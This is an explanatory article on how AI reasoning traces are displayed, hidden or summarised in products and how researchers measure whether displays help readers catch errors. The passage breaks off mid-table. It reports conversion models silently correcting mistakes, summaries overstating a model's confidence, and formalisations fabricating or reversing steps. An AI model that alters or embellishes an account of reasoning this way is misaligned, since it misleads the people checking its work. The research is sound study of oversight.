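# Showing AI reasoning as graphs, code or step-by-step playback, and what it does to readers' understanding

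## What readers are shown when a model reasons

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps, current models write intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called a *chain of thought*, and their full text for one answer, as the model produced it, is a *reasoning trace*. The person who asked the question may see that text, a summary of it, a diagram, a few lines of code or nothing. The form in which a reader sees the reasoning is its *display format*. Designers have begun to present traces in new formats, and researchers have run experiments to test whether these help readers understand more.

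A small example shows what a chain of thought looks like. Suppose someone asks for the floor area of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, where each tile is a six-inch square. In plain text, the reasoning could run:

> The floor is 10 tiles wide and each tile is 6 inches, so the width is 60 inches. It is 20 tiles long, so the length is 120 inches. There are 12 inches in a foot, so the width is 5 feet and the length is 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

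The paragraph is shorter and tidier than most real traces. It contains five computed values (60, 120, 5, 10 and 50), and each follows from the question or from earlier text. A reader can also confirm the result by noting that a six-inch tile covers a quarter of a square foot, so 200 of them cover 50 square feet.

### Why the text is so long

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how users put step-by-step solutions to other problems into the prompt, which led the model to write out steps for the new problem and do better on complex questions. Later, a short cue such as "let's think step by step" was enough to produce the steps. Developers went on to train models on solutions the models had generated themselves, and then to build reasoning models, which write a trace before the answer without special prompting.

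The reasoning steps a model writes contribute to its answer. A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so any result it has already written becomes input to everything that follows. Anthropic writes in *Thinking*, its guide for developers who use the Claude models, that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change approach halfway. With thinking on, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the approaches that fail. The failed attempts stay in the trace as text.

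According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to the GPT-5.5 generation, models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model from early 2025. That is around 11,000 words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, though formulas make the conversion rough. Users can also adjust the length. In ChatGPT, a slider sets how much the model thinks, from "Instant" upwards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

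Traces are hard to read partly because they are long, but also because the text runs in the order the model wrote it, which may not be the order of the finished argument. The model may correct a value from the first page on the sixth, with nothing on the first page to show the change. Felder and colleagues summarise earlier analyses that found long stretches of planning with little progress and approaches abandoned too soon. People cope with so much text by skimming, which itself takes concentration.

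The same team gave four experts a raw trace and some early visual prototypes. One expert said of the raw trace that "there was everything and you had to scroll". In the prototypes, all four read the summaries first and opened the detail selectively. Four people are too few to establish much, but the complaint is easy to believe. A summary alone has a drawback too, because readers cannot trace a claim back to the passage it came from.

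### Computation, trace and display

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean three different things, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about displays. The *computation* is the arithmetic the model does on long lists of numbers to produce each token. The *trace* is the text the model produces. The *display* is how a product or researcher presents that text. In the bathroom floor example, the trace is the paragraph above, and the display could be that same paragraph or five boxes joined by lines. Neither resembles the computation, which is a vast number of multiplications.

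Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, make the same distinction between trace and display. They use "reasoning representation" for the form that users see, and they do not treat the trace as a faithful record of the computation, since earlier work has found written reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, go further and treat traces as "user-facing interface artifacts", to be studied for their effects on people. Some models have a gap between computation and trace by design. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model on "looped Transformers", which save computing power but leave some reasoning steps out of the chain of thought.

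Keeping the layers apart helps when something looks wrong. Suppose a diagram of the tile problem has no line between the length in inches and the length in feet. The model may never have written the conversion down, or the software that drew the diagram may have left it out. A reader who sees only the diagram cannot tell which. If the software instead adds a line for a step the model never wrote, the error is harder to notice because the reasoning looks more complete than it was.

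### What products show in late 2026

The large American developers do not show customers the raw reasoning traces of the models they host. Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought on the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, but gives developers a summary if they request one. Google does the same with what it calls the "raw thoughts" of its Gemini 3 models. SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, says in its guide *Reasoning* that developers using Grok 4.7 get a readable summary and an encrypted copy of the underlying reasoning. Their software can pass the encrypted copy back on the next turn, but nobody outside the company can read it. Customers of all four companies pay for the full trace, whether or not they see any of it.

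Other models do expose their chain of thought. According to the guide *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models return the chain of thought in one field and the answer in another. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and run, writes its raw chain of thought to a separate channel. OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

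| Product | With default settings | The most a user can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API (Claude 5 and later) | No reasoning text | Summary |
| Claude app | Collapsed panel | Summary |
| OpenAI API (GPT-5.5 generation) | No reasoning text | Summary |
| ChatGPT | Collapsed drop-down | Summary |
| Gemini API (Gemini 3) | No reasoning text | Summary |
| Grok 4.7 API | Summary, in the company's sample code | Summary |
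| DeepSeek V4 API | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| gpt-oss, on the user's own machine | Raw trace | Raw trace |

The defaults matter because most people never change them. The Gemini API returns only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the thinking text is speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server does not have to send the thinking first.

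The chat apps make the reasoning available but keep it closed until the user opens it. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the Claude app shows a timer while the model works and a "Thinking" section above the response that users can click to expand. Occasionally a safety system flags something in the thinking text, which then breaks off with a message that the rest is not available. ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that users can open, as Fernandes and colleagues note.

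These panels show a rewritten version of the trace. Anthropic has one model do the thinking and another write the summary. SpaceXSI's sample summary for a question about a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff reads like a textbook solution. It uses conservation of energy to get about 42.4 metres per second and includes the point that the launch angle makes no difference. If the model first tried to split the velocity into components and gave up, the summary doesn't show it.

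In a sample from OpenAI, a model is asked for the capital of France. The reasoning summary includes the thought, about Paris, that it "might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", but the answer is one plain sentence without any such touch. A reader without the raw trace cannot tell whether the idea was in the original reasoning or, if it was, where the model dropped it.

The companies give different reasons for this. OpenAI cites safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. Developers who ask recent Claude models to put their reasoning in the body of the answer may get a refusal. When Google hid Gemini's raw thoughts, VentureBeat quoted the product manager Logan Kilpatrick as saying that the share of people who read thoughts in the Gemini app "is very small", though he gave no figure. If he is right, even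 a well-designed display of reasoning may help few readers, because most won't open it.

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking for Claude, it chose to show the thought process "in raw form", partly to make Claude's answers easier to understand and check. The panel now shows a summary, but the company's current help page still recommends it for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. Readers can use a summary to check whether an argument is coherent, and it may well expose a bad assumption, but they can't see a faulty step in the trace that the summary left out.

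The same restriction limits anyone who wants to redraw reasoning. An outsider who graphs the thinking text of a hosted Claude or GPT model is graphing a summary. Researchers who need the full text use open-weight models. Felder and colleagues designed their visualisations around the structure of traces from DeepSeek-R1. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 to show people answers and summaries, but had to switch to gpt-oss-20b to show them a full trace. They first screened their questions so that the two models scored equally on them, but the people who saw the full trace were still reading text written by a different model.

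### Other formats, and what a reader does with them

Designers have tried three main alternatives to running text. In a *node-link graph*, each value or step is a box, with lines to it from the boxes it depends on. A *program trace* shows the reasoning as lines of code or pseudocode, with the value of each variable after each line. *Playback* shows the reasoning one step at a time, with controls to move forward and back.

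Whether any of these improves on a paragraph depends on what the reader is trying to do. One task is to follow the reasoning: to see what each step contributes and which earlier values it uses. Another is to check it, which means saying whether it is right and, if not, where it goes wrong. The third is to decide whether to rely on the answer. Lim and colleagues build their experiment on nearly the same division, under the names structural understanding, error detection and localisation, and trust calibration. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next, as a flawed version of the bathroom calculation makes plain:

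> The floor is 10 tiles wide and each tile is 6 inches, so the width is 60 inches. It is 20 tiles long, so the length is 120 inches. There are 12 inches in a foot, so the width is 5 feet and the length is 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

This version is as easy to follow as the correct one, with the steps in the same order and a visible source for every value. The only error is converting 120 inches to 12 feet instead of 10, and the arithmetic after that is correct for the wrong number. A reader who checks only the last line finds that 5 times 12 is 60. Someone skimming could easily miss the error because the sentence containing it already uses 12 as the number of inches in a foot, and 60 has already appeared as the width in inches. To catch it, the reader has to stop at the third sentence and redo one division, which the text does not write out.

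Whether to rely on the answer is a separate decision, and it depends on the stakes as well as on the trace. Someone who buys sealant for 60 square feet instead of the correct 50 ends up with a fifth too much, and for a loss that small it may be reasonable not to read the steps. If the figure were a dose of medicine, the division would be worth redoing. A reader can err by accepting 60 because the steps look orderly, or by rejecting 50 because the layout looks suspicious.

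## How to measure whether a display helps

In most experiments on display formats, researchers take reasoning traces whose correctness they already know, put an error into some of them, and show the traces to participants in one or more formats. Studies differ in what they measure, and a display can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What the studies record

The basic measure is *verification accuracy*, the share of traces that a reader correctly labels right or wrong. A reader who rejects the 60-square-foot bathroom because it sounds too big gets the same credit as one who finds the bad division, so researchers also measure *localisation accuracy*, the share of flawed traces in which the reader picks the step that contains the error. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, made participants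 type in the faulty step, partly to rule out guessing. Lim and colleagues had theirs choose from a list of the steps that included "No error" and "I cannot determine".

The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct traces that a reader wrongly calls flawed. Studies also record effort. Zhou and colleagues recorded how long each participant spent on each trace, and dropped four people who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400. Time is an ambiguous measure, since a fast reader may have understood quickly or given up. Some researchers ask about *workload* directly. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) had people rate the mental demand, effort and frustration of reading different kinds of trace.

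*Stated preference* is the format people say they would choose. *Reliance* is whether they accept the AI's answer, and *over-reliance* is accepting an answer that is wrong. Lim and colleagues asked participants to rate how far they would rely on the reasoning on a five-point scale, which measures intention rather than action. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a measure closer to behaviour called "false trust", which is the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong.

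### Why accuracy depends on the mix of traces

Let p be the share of traces that contain an error, H the share of those that the reader catches, and F the false alarm rate. Then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term covers the flawed traces the reader caught and the second covers the correct traces the reader accepted.

A hypothetical reader catches 90% of flawed traces but also rejects half of the correct ones, so H = 0.9 and F = 0.5. If 90 out of 100 traces are flawed, this reader catches 81 and accepts 5 of the 10 correct ones, for an accuracy of 86%. If only 10 are flawed, the same reader catches 9 and accepts 45 of the 90 correct ones, for an accuracy of 54%.

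Worse, someone who called every trace flawed without reading any would score 90% on the first set, which has the same mix of flawed and sound traces that each participant in Zhou and colleagues' study saw. False trust differs even more between the two sets. Of the traces the invented reader accepts, 64% are wrong in the first set and about 2% in the second.

One remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the reader's success rates on flawed and correct traces, calculated as (H + 1 − F) / 2. The invented reader gets 0.70 whatever the mix of flawed and correct traces, and the person who rejects every trace gets 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

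Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges of model output. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses contained a violation. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Plain accuracy favours B, by 90% to 85%, but balanced accuracy, which gives the two error rates equal weight, favours A, by 0.81 to 0.75. B makes fewer mistakes in total, so which judge is better in practice depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

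### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers another remedy. Suppose every trace gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Flawed traces give a stronger impression on average, but both kinds vary and they overlap. The reader calls a trace flawed when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions from both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

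d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Since z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28, the invented reader's d′ is about 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean the reader could not tell flawed traces from correct ones.

The table adds two more invented readers with the same d′ but different thresholds.

| Reader | H | F | Accuracy, 90% flawed | Accuracy, 10% flawed | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
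|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 0.90 | 0.50 | 86% | 54% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Trusting | 0.50 | 0.10 | 54% | 86% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Neutral | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74% | 74% | 0.74 | 1.28 |

The suspicious, trusting and neutral readers are equally good at telling flawed traces from correct ones, but the suspicious reader scores 32 points higher than the trusting reader on one mix of traces and 32 points lower on the other. The neutral reader's balanced accuracy of 0.74 shows that this measure still depends a little on the threshold.

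If most of the test traces are flawed, a new layout could raise accuracy just by making readers more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with language models that audit other models' work, where a single accuracy score cannot separate better judgement from more suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to tests of how well job candidates check an AI's output.

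The method needs a reasonable number of traces of both kinds. A reader with no false alarms has F = 0, and z(0) is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme rates. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. If a participant saw only one correct trace, the corrected false alarm rate can only be 0.25 or 0.75, which is too coarse to describe that person.

People change their behaviour when the mix of cases changes, and no formula removes this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing the share of each. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous, and wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy cells when 90% were. Reading a chain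 of thought is a different task, but a similar shift seems likely. If so, a study in which half the traces are flawed will overstate the share of errors people catch when a model is nearly always right.

### Error verifiability

Readers who judge 80% of answers correctly after seeing the reasoning might have done as well from the answers alone. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) designed a measure called *error verifiability* to deal with this problem in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. It measures how far a justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation shown with an answer, helps a rater tell whether the answer is correct.

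One measure of whether a justification helps starts with a rater who sees only the question and the answer, and judges whether the answer is right. The responses fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether this rater judged it correctly. A second rater, who also sees the justification, then judges each response. The score is the unweighted average of the second rater's accuracy in each of the four groups. Random verdicts give 0.5, and 1.0 means that raters with the justification always judged correctly.

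These are the results for two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right, rater correct without justification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Answer right, rater mistaken without justification | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Answer wrong, rater correct without justification | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Answer wrong, rater mistaken without justification | 0.07 | 0.47 |
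| **Error verifiability** | **0.57** | **0.76** |
| Share of problems the model solved | 96% | 75% |

DeepSeek-V3 is much better at arithmetic. But when it was wrong, its justifications usually convinced the raters that it was right, even when the answer alone had not. The lower two shares in its column are imprecise because they are based on the 4% of its answers that were wrong in a sample of 200 questions.

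The raters here were small language models, because human verdicts on this scale would have cost too much. To check whether the models were a reasonable substitute, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition-level maths problems. When justifications were shown, agreement between students and models was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call that high, though the usual label is "moderate". The students were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The gap is about four verdicts out of 152, so the justifications don't appear to have affected the students' accuracy.

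The team then looked for changes that would raise the score. Using a more capable model generally didn't, and across seven models the more accurate ones tended to score lower. They also count post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) as a failure, but in their own figures the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and last stage on all four benchmarks, for both model families they followed. Most of the gain came early. On GSM8K the score then fell when developers trained the models on people's preferences, even as accuracy rose.

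Rewriting the justification did little to improve the score. Numbered steps, a more formal style and a simpler style each lowered it on GSM8K for every model. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain typically raised it by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well.

Two methods succeeded:

- *Reflect-and-rephrase*, for maths, compares the response with several alternative responses to the same problem and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.
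- *Oracle-rephrase*, for factual questions, has a stronger model check each claim and inserts a visible note beside any that is false or that it cannot verify. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

Both add information that the original justification lacked. In effect, each runs a second check and includes the result in the text. This is only weak evidence against graphs and playback, which just rearrange existing information, because the raters were language models. A numbered list doesn't save a model any scrolling or effort to remember, so its failure to help them doesn't show much about whether it would help people.

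### Why liking a display is not enough

Asking people which display they prefer, or whether they understood it, is much easier than testing them on planted errors. But Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed that the answers can be badly misleading. Participants looked at photographs of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level and was right three times in four. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

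In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about the fat content of plates of food. This *proxy task* tests whether people can follow the AI, in the hope that the result shows how well they would do when using it. When asked which AI they would rather work with, 62% chose the one that showed similar plates over the one that listed ingredients. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists.

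When the AI was wrong, people also did worse with ingredient lists, getting the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 63% with similar plates. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the two displays. The main results held when the team repeated both experiments.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. The prediction task required people to study the explanations, so they preferred the kind that was easier to study. In the real task they could ignore the explanation and accept the advice, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI seem competent even if nobody checked the list.

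Lim and colleagues also found a gap between preference and performance for reasoning formats. Error-hunting experiments don't fully avoid the problem, because their participants read the trace only after researchers tell them to judge it. Nobody tells a person using a chat app to do this, and the reasoning is hidden in a closed panel.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) also points to effort as the reason explanations so rarely lead to *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer with less effort than working it out from scratch.

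Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or take the AI's word. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists, but checking a route is still far quicker than searching for one. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that a route to one exit will barely help, because the person still has to find routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

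Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five show complementary performance, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either alone. They judge that it did not allow verification in the other 24, and 21 of those show no complementary performance. The remaining three do, but they also show it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The close fit calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves when the results were already public.

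Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, but the usual definition counts the person as over-reliant when the AI errs. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. This is fairer to the reader but harder to measure, because the researcher has to estimate how well the person and the AI would each have done alone.

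On this account, the layout of an explanation matters as well as its content, because both affect how much effort it takes to check. In the flawed bathroom calculation, the reader has to notice that 120 inches became 12 feet and then do a division missing from the text. A display that showed "120 ÷ 12 = 12" on one line would let the reader check the conversion at a glance. A diagram with "120 inches" and "12 feet" in boxes joined by a line would look clearer than the paragraph, but the reader would still have to do the same division.

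## Turning reasoning text into structured data

A reasoning trace is continuous text, so something has to mark where each step begins and ends before software can put "120 inches" in a box or show a calculation on its own screen. A full conversion has four stages: cutting the trace into steps, labeling what each step does, recording which earlier steps it uses, and rendering the result. Playback can work with only the step boundaries, but a node-link graph also needs the record of which steps use which.

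Reasoning traces follow no fixed grammar, so designers usually use a language model for at least part of the conversion. The reader then depends on two models, one that wrote the reasoning and another that rearranged it.

### Tags and templates

Zhou and colleagues started from worked solutions to GSM8K problems, four to seven steps long, and not from raw traces. They gave each problem and its solution to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which marked up the content with tags. Facts from the question, steps in words, formulas, calculations, variables and the final output each had a tag, and a "wrongstep" tag gave the position of any planted error. In this scheme the flawed bathroom calculation might look like this:

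```
<fact>tiles_wide = 10</fact>
<fact>tiles_long = 20</fact>
<fact>tile_side = 6 inches</fact>

<step id="1">Find the width in inches.</step>
<formula>width_in = tiles_wide × tile_side</formula>
<calculation>10 × 6 = 60</calculation>
<var>width_in = 60</var>

<step id="2">Find the length in inches.</step>
<formula>length_in = tiles_long × tile_side</formula>
<calculation>20 × 6 = 120</calculation>
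<var>length_in = 120</var>

<step id="3">Convert the width to feet.</step>
<formula>width_ft = width_in ÷ 12</formula>
<calculation>60 ÷ 12 = 5</calculation>
<var>width_ft = 5</var>

<step id="4">Convert the length to feet.</step>
<formula>length_ft = length_in ÷ 12</formula>
<calculation>120 ÷ 12 = 12</calculation>
<var>length_ft = 12</var>

<step id="5">Multiply to get the area.</step>
<formula>area = width_ft × length_ft</formula>
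<calculation>5 × 12 = 60</calculation>
<var>area = 60</var>

<wrongstep>4</wrongstep>
<output>60 square feet</output>
```

The tagged version contains more information than the original paragraph. To fill the calculation tag for step 4, the converter has to split the sentence that converts both lengths and add the division that the paragraph left out. Any benefit to readers may therefore come partly from the added content rather than the layout.

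None of these tags records a dependency. A program could infer one from the variable names, since the formula for `length_ft` contains `length_in`, but matching numbers would lead to errors because 12 and 60 each stand for two different things here.

A second model call combined the tags with a template for one of the four formats and wrote the finished web page. Zhou and colleagues produced 2,000 pages this way, from 500 explanations. They tagged first so that every format would have the same content and any difference in participants' scores would come from the format.

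That only works if the second call copies the tags exactly. A program filling in a template would do so every time, but a model writes each page from scratch and could change a number in the graph version but not in the text version. Zhou and colleagues don't report checking the finished pages against the tagged solutions. If a page lost its planted error, the study would have marked participants wrong for calling the reasoning correct. A handful of such pages among 2,000 would barely change the averages.

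### Phases and line breaks

Felder and colleagues had a harder job with ReTrace because they worked with raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. A "separator" module cuts the trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. An "annotator" sends them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorts consecutive pieces into groups and writes a label and a summary for each. A "visualizer" then puts everything into one file that both of ReTrace's displays can read.

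Gemini refers to the pieces of the trace by number, and ordinary code looks up the original words, so Gemini never has to copy the trace and can't alter it. A reader who doubts a summary can open the group and find DeepSeek-R1's own text.

The labels form two levels:

| Phase | Labels within the phase |
|---|---|
| Problem definition and scoping | Rephrase; define goal |
| Initial solution and exploration | Decomposition and execution; first answer; confidence qualification |
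| Iterative refinement and verification (optional) | Pausing to rethink; correction; re-examine; try alternative; abandonment |
| Final decision | Stating confidence; preparing output |

Felder and colleagues adapted this taxonomy from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Marjanović and colleagues had read through the model's traces looking for recurring patterns. GPT-4o then labelled 400 traces, and the researchers inspected the results. Felder and colleagues call the taxonomy validated, but *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the schemes whose developers did not measure whether human annotators agree. The taxonomy also may not suit other models. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

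Each phase has to be an unbroken run of steps, which fits poorly with how often models check their work partway through a solution. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 such checks per trace, compared with about six checks of a finished answer. ReTrace's lower-level labels can mark some of the mid-solution checks, but a reader who stays at the top level sees one block called "initial solution".

Splitting reasoning text at line breaks takes little compute and leaves the wording unchanged, but DeepSeek-R1's line breaks do not consistently match its units of thought, according to Marjanović and colleagues. Most researchers split at blank lines instead. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, which helps keep code and multi-line algebra intact. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026)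 describes a parser that looks for words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports blank lines as a practical default but notes that researchers have done little to test any of these rules.

The flawed bathroom paragraph has no line breaks and none of those words, so these rules would leave it as a single step. Separating the bad conversion from the good one requires interpreting what the sentence means.

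### Asking the model for structure directly

The answering model can also write its steps in a form that a program can read. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) does this with XML, a standard system of tags. A program reads the tags using fixed rules, and the diagram library Mermaid draws the boxes. No second model interprets the text, so a wrong number in a box came from the answering model.

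The drawback is that asking for tagged steps changes what the model writes. With a hosted reasoning model, the tagged steps are part of the answer, and the trace that came before them stays hidden. The parser also needs properly formatted output. In the ReasonGraph paper, users rated parsing reliability 4.9 out of 5, but that rating doesn't measure how often the software parsed outputs correctly. For long traces, ReasonGraph reduces each box to a step name and a short description, which brings back the risks of summarising.

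### Repairs, gaps and invented links

For readers looking for mistakes, the most damaging conversion error is when the model corrects a mistake in the trace without marking the change. If the trace gives the wrong answer to 120 ÷ 12, a model that has just written "120 ÷ 12 =" may well continue with 10, and the display would then show a correct calculation.

The closest evidence comes from grading students' work. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) includes a solution in which a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the page three times, and on the third run it corrected the sum without flagging the change. Telling the model not to correct errors prevented this in repeated runs on the same page, but the researchers warn that the instruction cannot eliminate the problem entirely. This evidence comes from one page and one small model working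 from an image, so it shows that silent correction happens but not how often.

Other researchers try to prevent this in their prompts. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), also on handwritten work, has the model transcribe mistakes exactly as written. The prompt in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) forbids the model from improving a trace, even where the reasoning is wrong.

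Translating reasoning into a stricter language raises the same problem. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), one model turns another's proof steps into formal logic so that software can check them. If the translation makes a flawed step valid, the software will miss the error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists omitted statements, fabricated statements and reversed implications among the errors in such translations. In a graph, a reversed implication would appear as an arrow pointing the wrong way.

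Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, found gaps and false links in a similar task, where models drew dependency graphs for questions that take two to four steps to answer. The models worked from the question and source documents, not from a trace, but a converter could make the same errors. On the four-step questions, Llama-3.1-70B's graphs were about one step short on average. Even when given all the steps, it replaced a proper link with a shortcut in 19% of cases, often straight to the final answer. A shortcut in the bathroom graph could run from "120 inches" to the area, and a reader who followed it would miss the faulty division.

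Some disagreement about links arises because papers define a dependency differently. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) links a step to whatever it uses as a premise and attaches a confidence to each link. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to extract the links and requires a minimal list of dependencies, so that the step would no longer follow if any item were missing. This test does not work for a flawed step. For example, if a step converts 120 inches to 12 feet, the result does not follow whatever the list contains, so the test cannot distinguish a good list from a bad one.

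In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by defining a step's premises as those needed to judge whether the step is right. For the bad conversion, those are the 120 inches and the 12 inches in a foot, which a person checking it would want to see. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a missing premise matters more than an extra one, because an extra one doesn't stop anyone from checking the step. That is reasonable for software, but for a person reading a graph, each extra line adds clutter and suggests support that isn't in the trace.

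Converters can also make a trace sound more certain than it was. In ReTrace's published sample, a problem about a girl saving for a $100 wallet, the trace ends "I think $5 is correct", but Gemini's summary describes this as "confidently stating that the final answer is $5". Elsewhere, passages that repeat the arithmetic and reach the same result are labeled "Correction", although they correct nothing and the taxonomy has "Re-examine" for such cases. Anyone who counted the labels would think the model had made several mistakes.

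Zhou and colleagues' scheme has no tag for doubt. A remark like "Wait, is that right?" is not a fact, a formula or a calculation, so it would have to be tagged as a step or left out. This hardly matters for tidy GSM8K solutions, but it would matter for a raw trace. ReasoningFlow keeps such remarks as "reflections", with links that show whether each one affirms, denies or expresses doubt about an earlier step.

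### What the checks catch

The simplest check is *schema validation*, in which a program confirms that a file has the expected structure. ReTrace checks Gemini's output this way. Schema validation can catch a missing summary or a malformed list, but it can't catch a repeated calculation mislabelled "Correction", because the structure is still correct.

A stronger way to check how a model has divided a trace is to rejoin the pieces and compare the result with the original. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires them to match character for character, which a program can test instantly. Lee and colleagues found that models' pieces often differed from the original, usually in spaces or mathematical symbols, and that some ran to more than 10,000 characters. They now split the trace into paragraphs by rule, have a model divide those further, and use an alignment algorithm to match any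 altered piece to the original text. The test doesn't work for Zhou and colleagues' tags, which restate the solution instead of dividing it up.

Links back to the original text, as in ReTrace, let readers check the summary themselves. The links help only readers who open them, and readers have little reason to do so when the summary reads smoothly.

Researchers sometimes report how often two models assign the same label. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) found 91% agreement between two models in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling the records of AI agents. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared three models and a simple keyword search, and every pair agreed on more than 85% of steps. Two models can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. The keyword result also suggests that the models rely heavily on words such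 as "Wait" and "Alternatively". If so, they may mislabel a step that changes direction without such a word.

### Measured accuracy

Measuring a converter's accuracy requires comparing its output with human labels. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how well models sort reasoning text into categories such as "plan", "explore" and "verify", taken from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. Worked examples and a detailed guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 44% to 76% on paragraphs, but only from 60% to 68% on sentences. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later used a similar scheme with eight categories and got better results from newer models.

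F1 is the usual score for links and step labels. It combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of the correct links or labels that it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Model | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label sentences (2025) | GPT-4.1 with guidebook and examples | Labelled traces | 68% correct |
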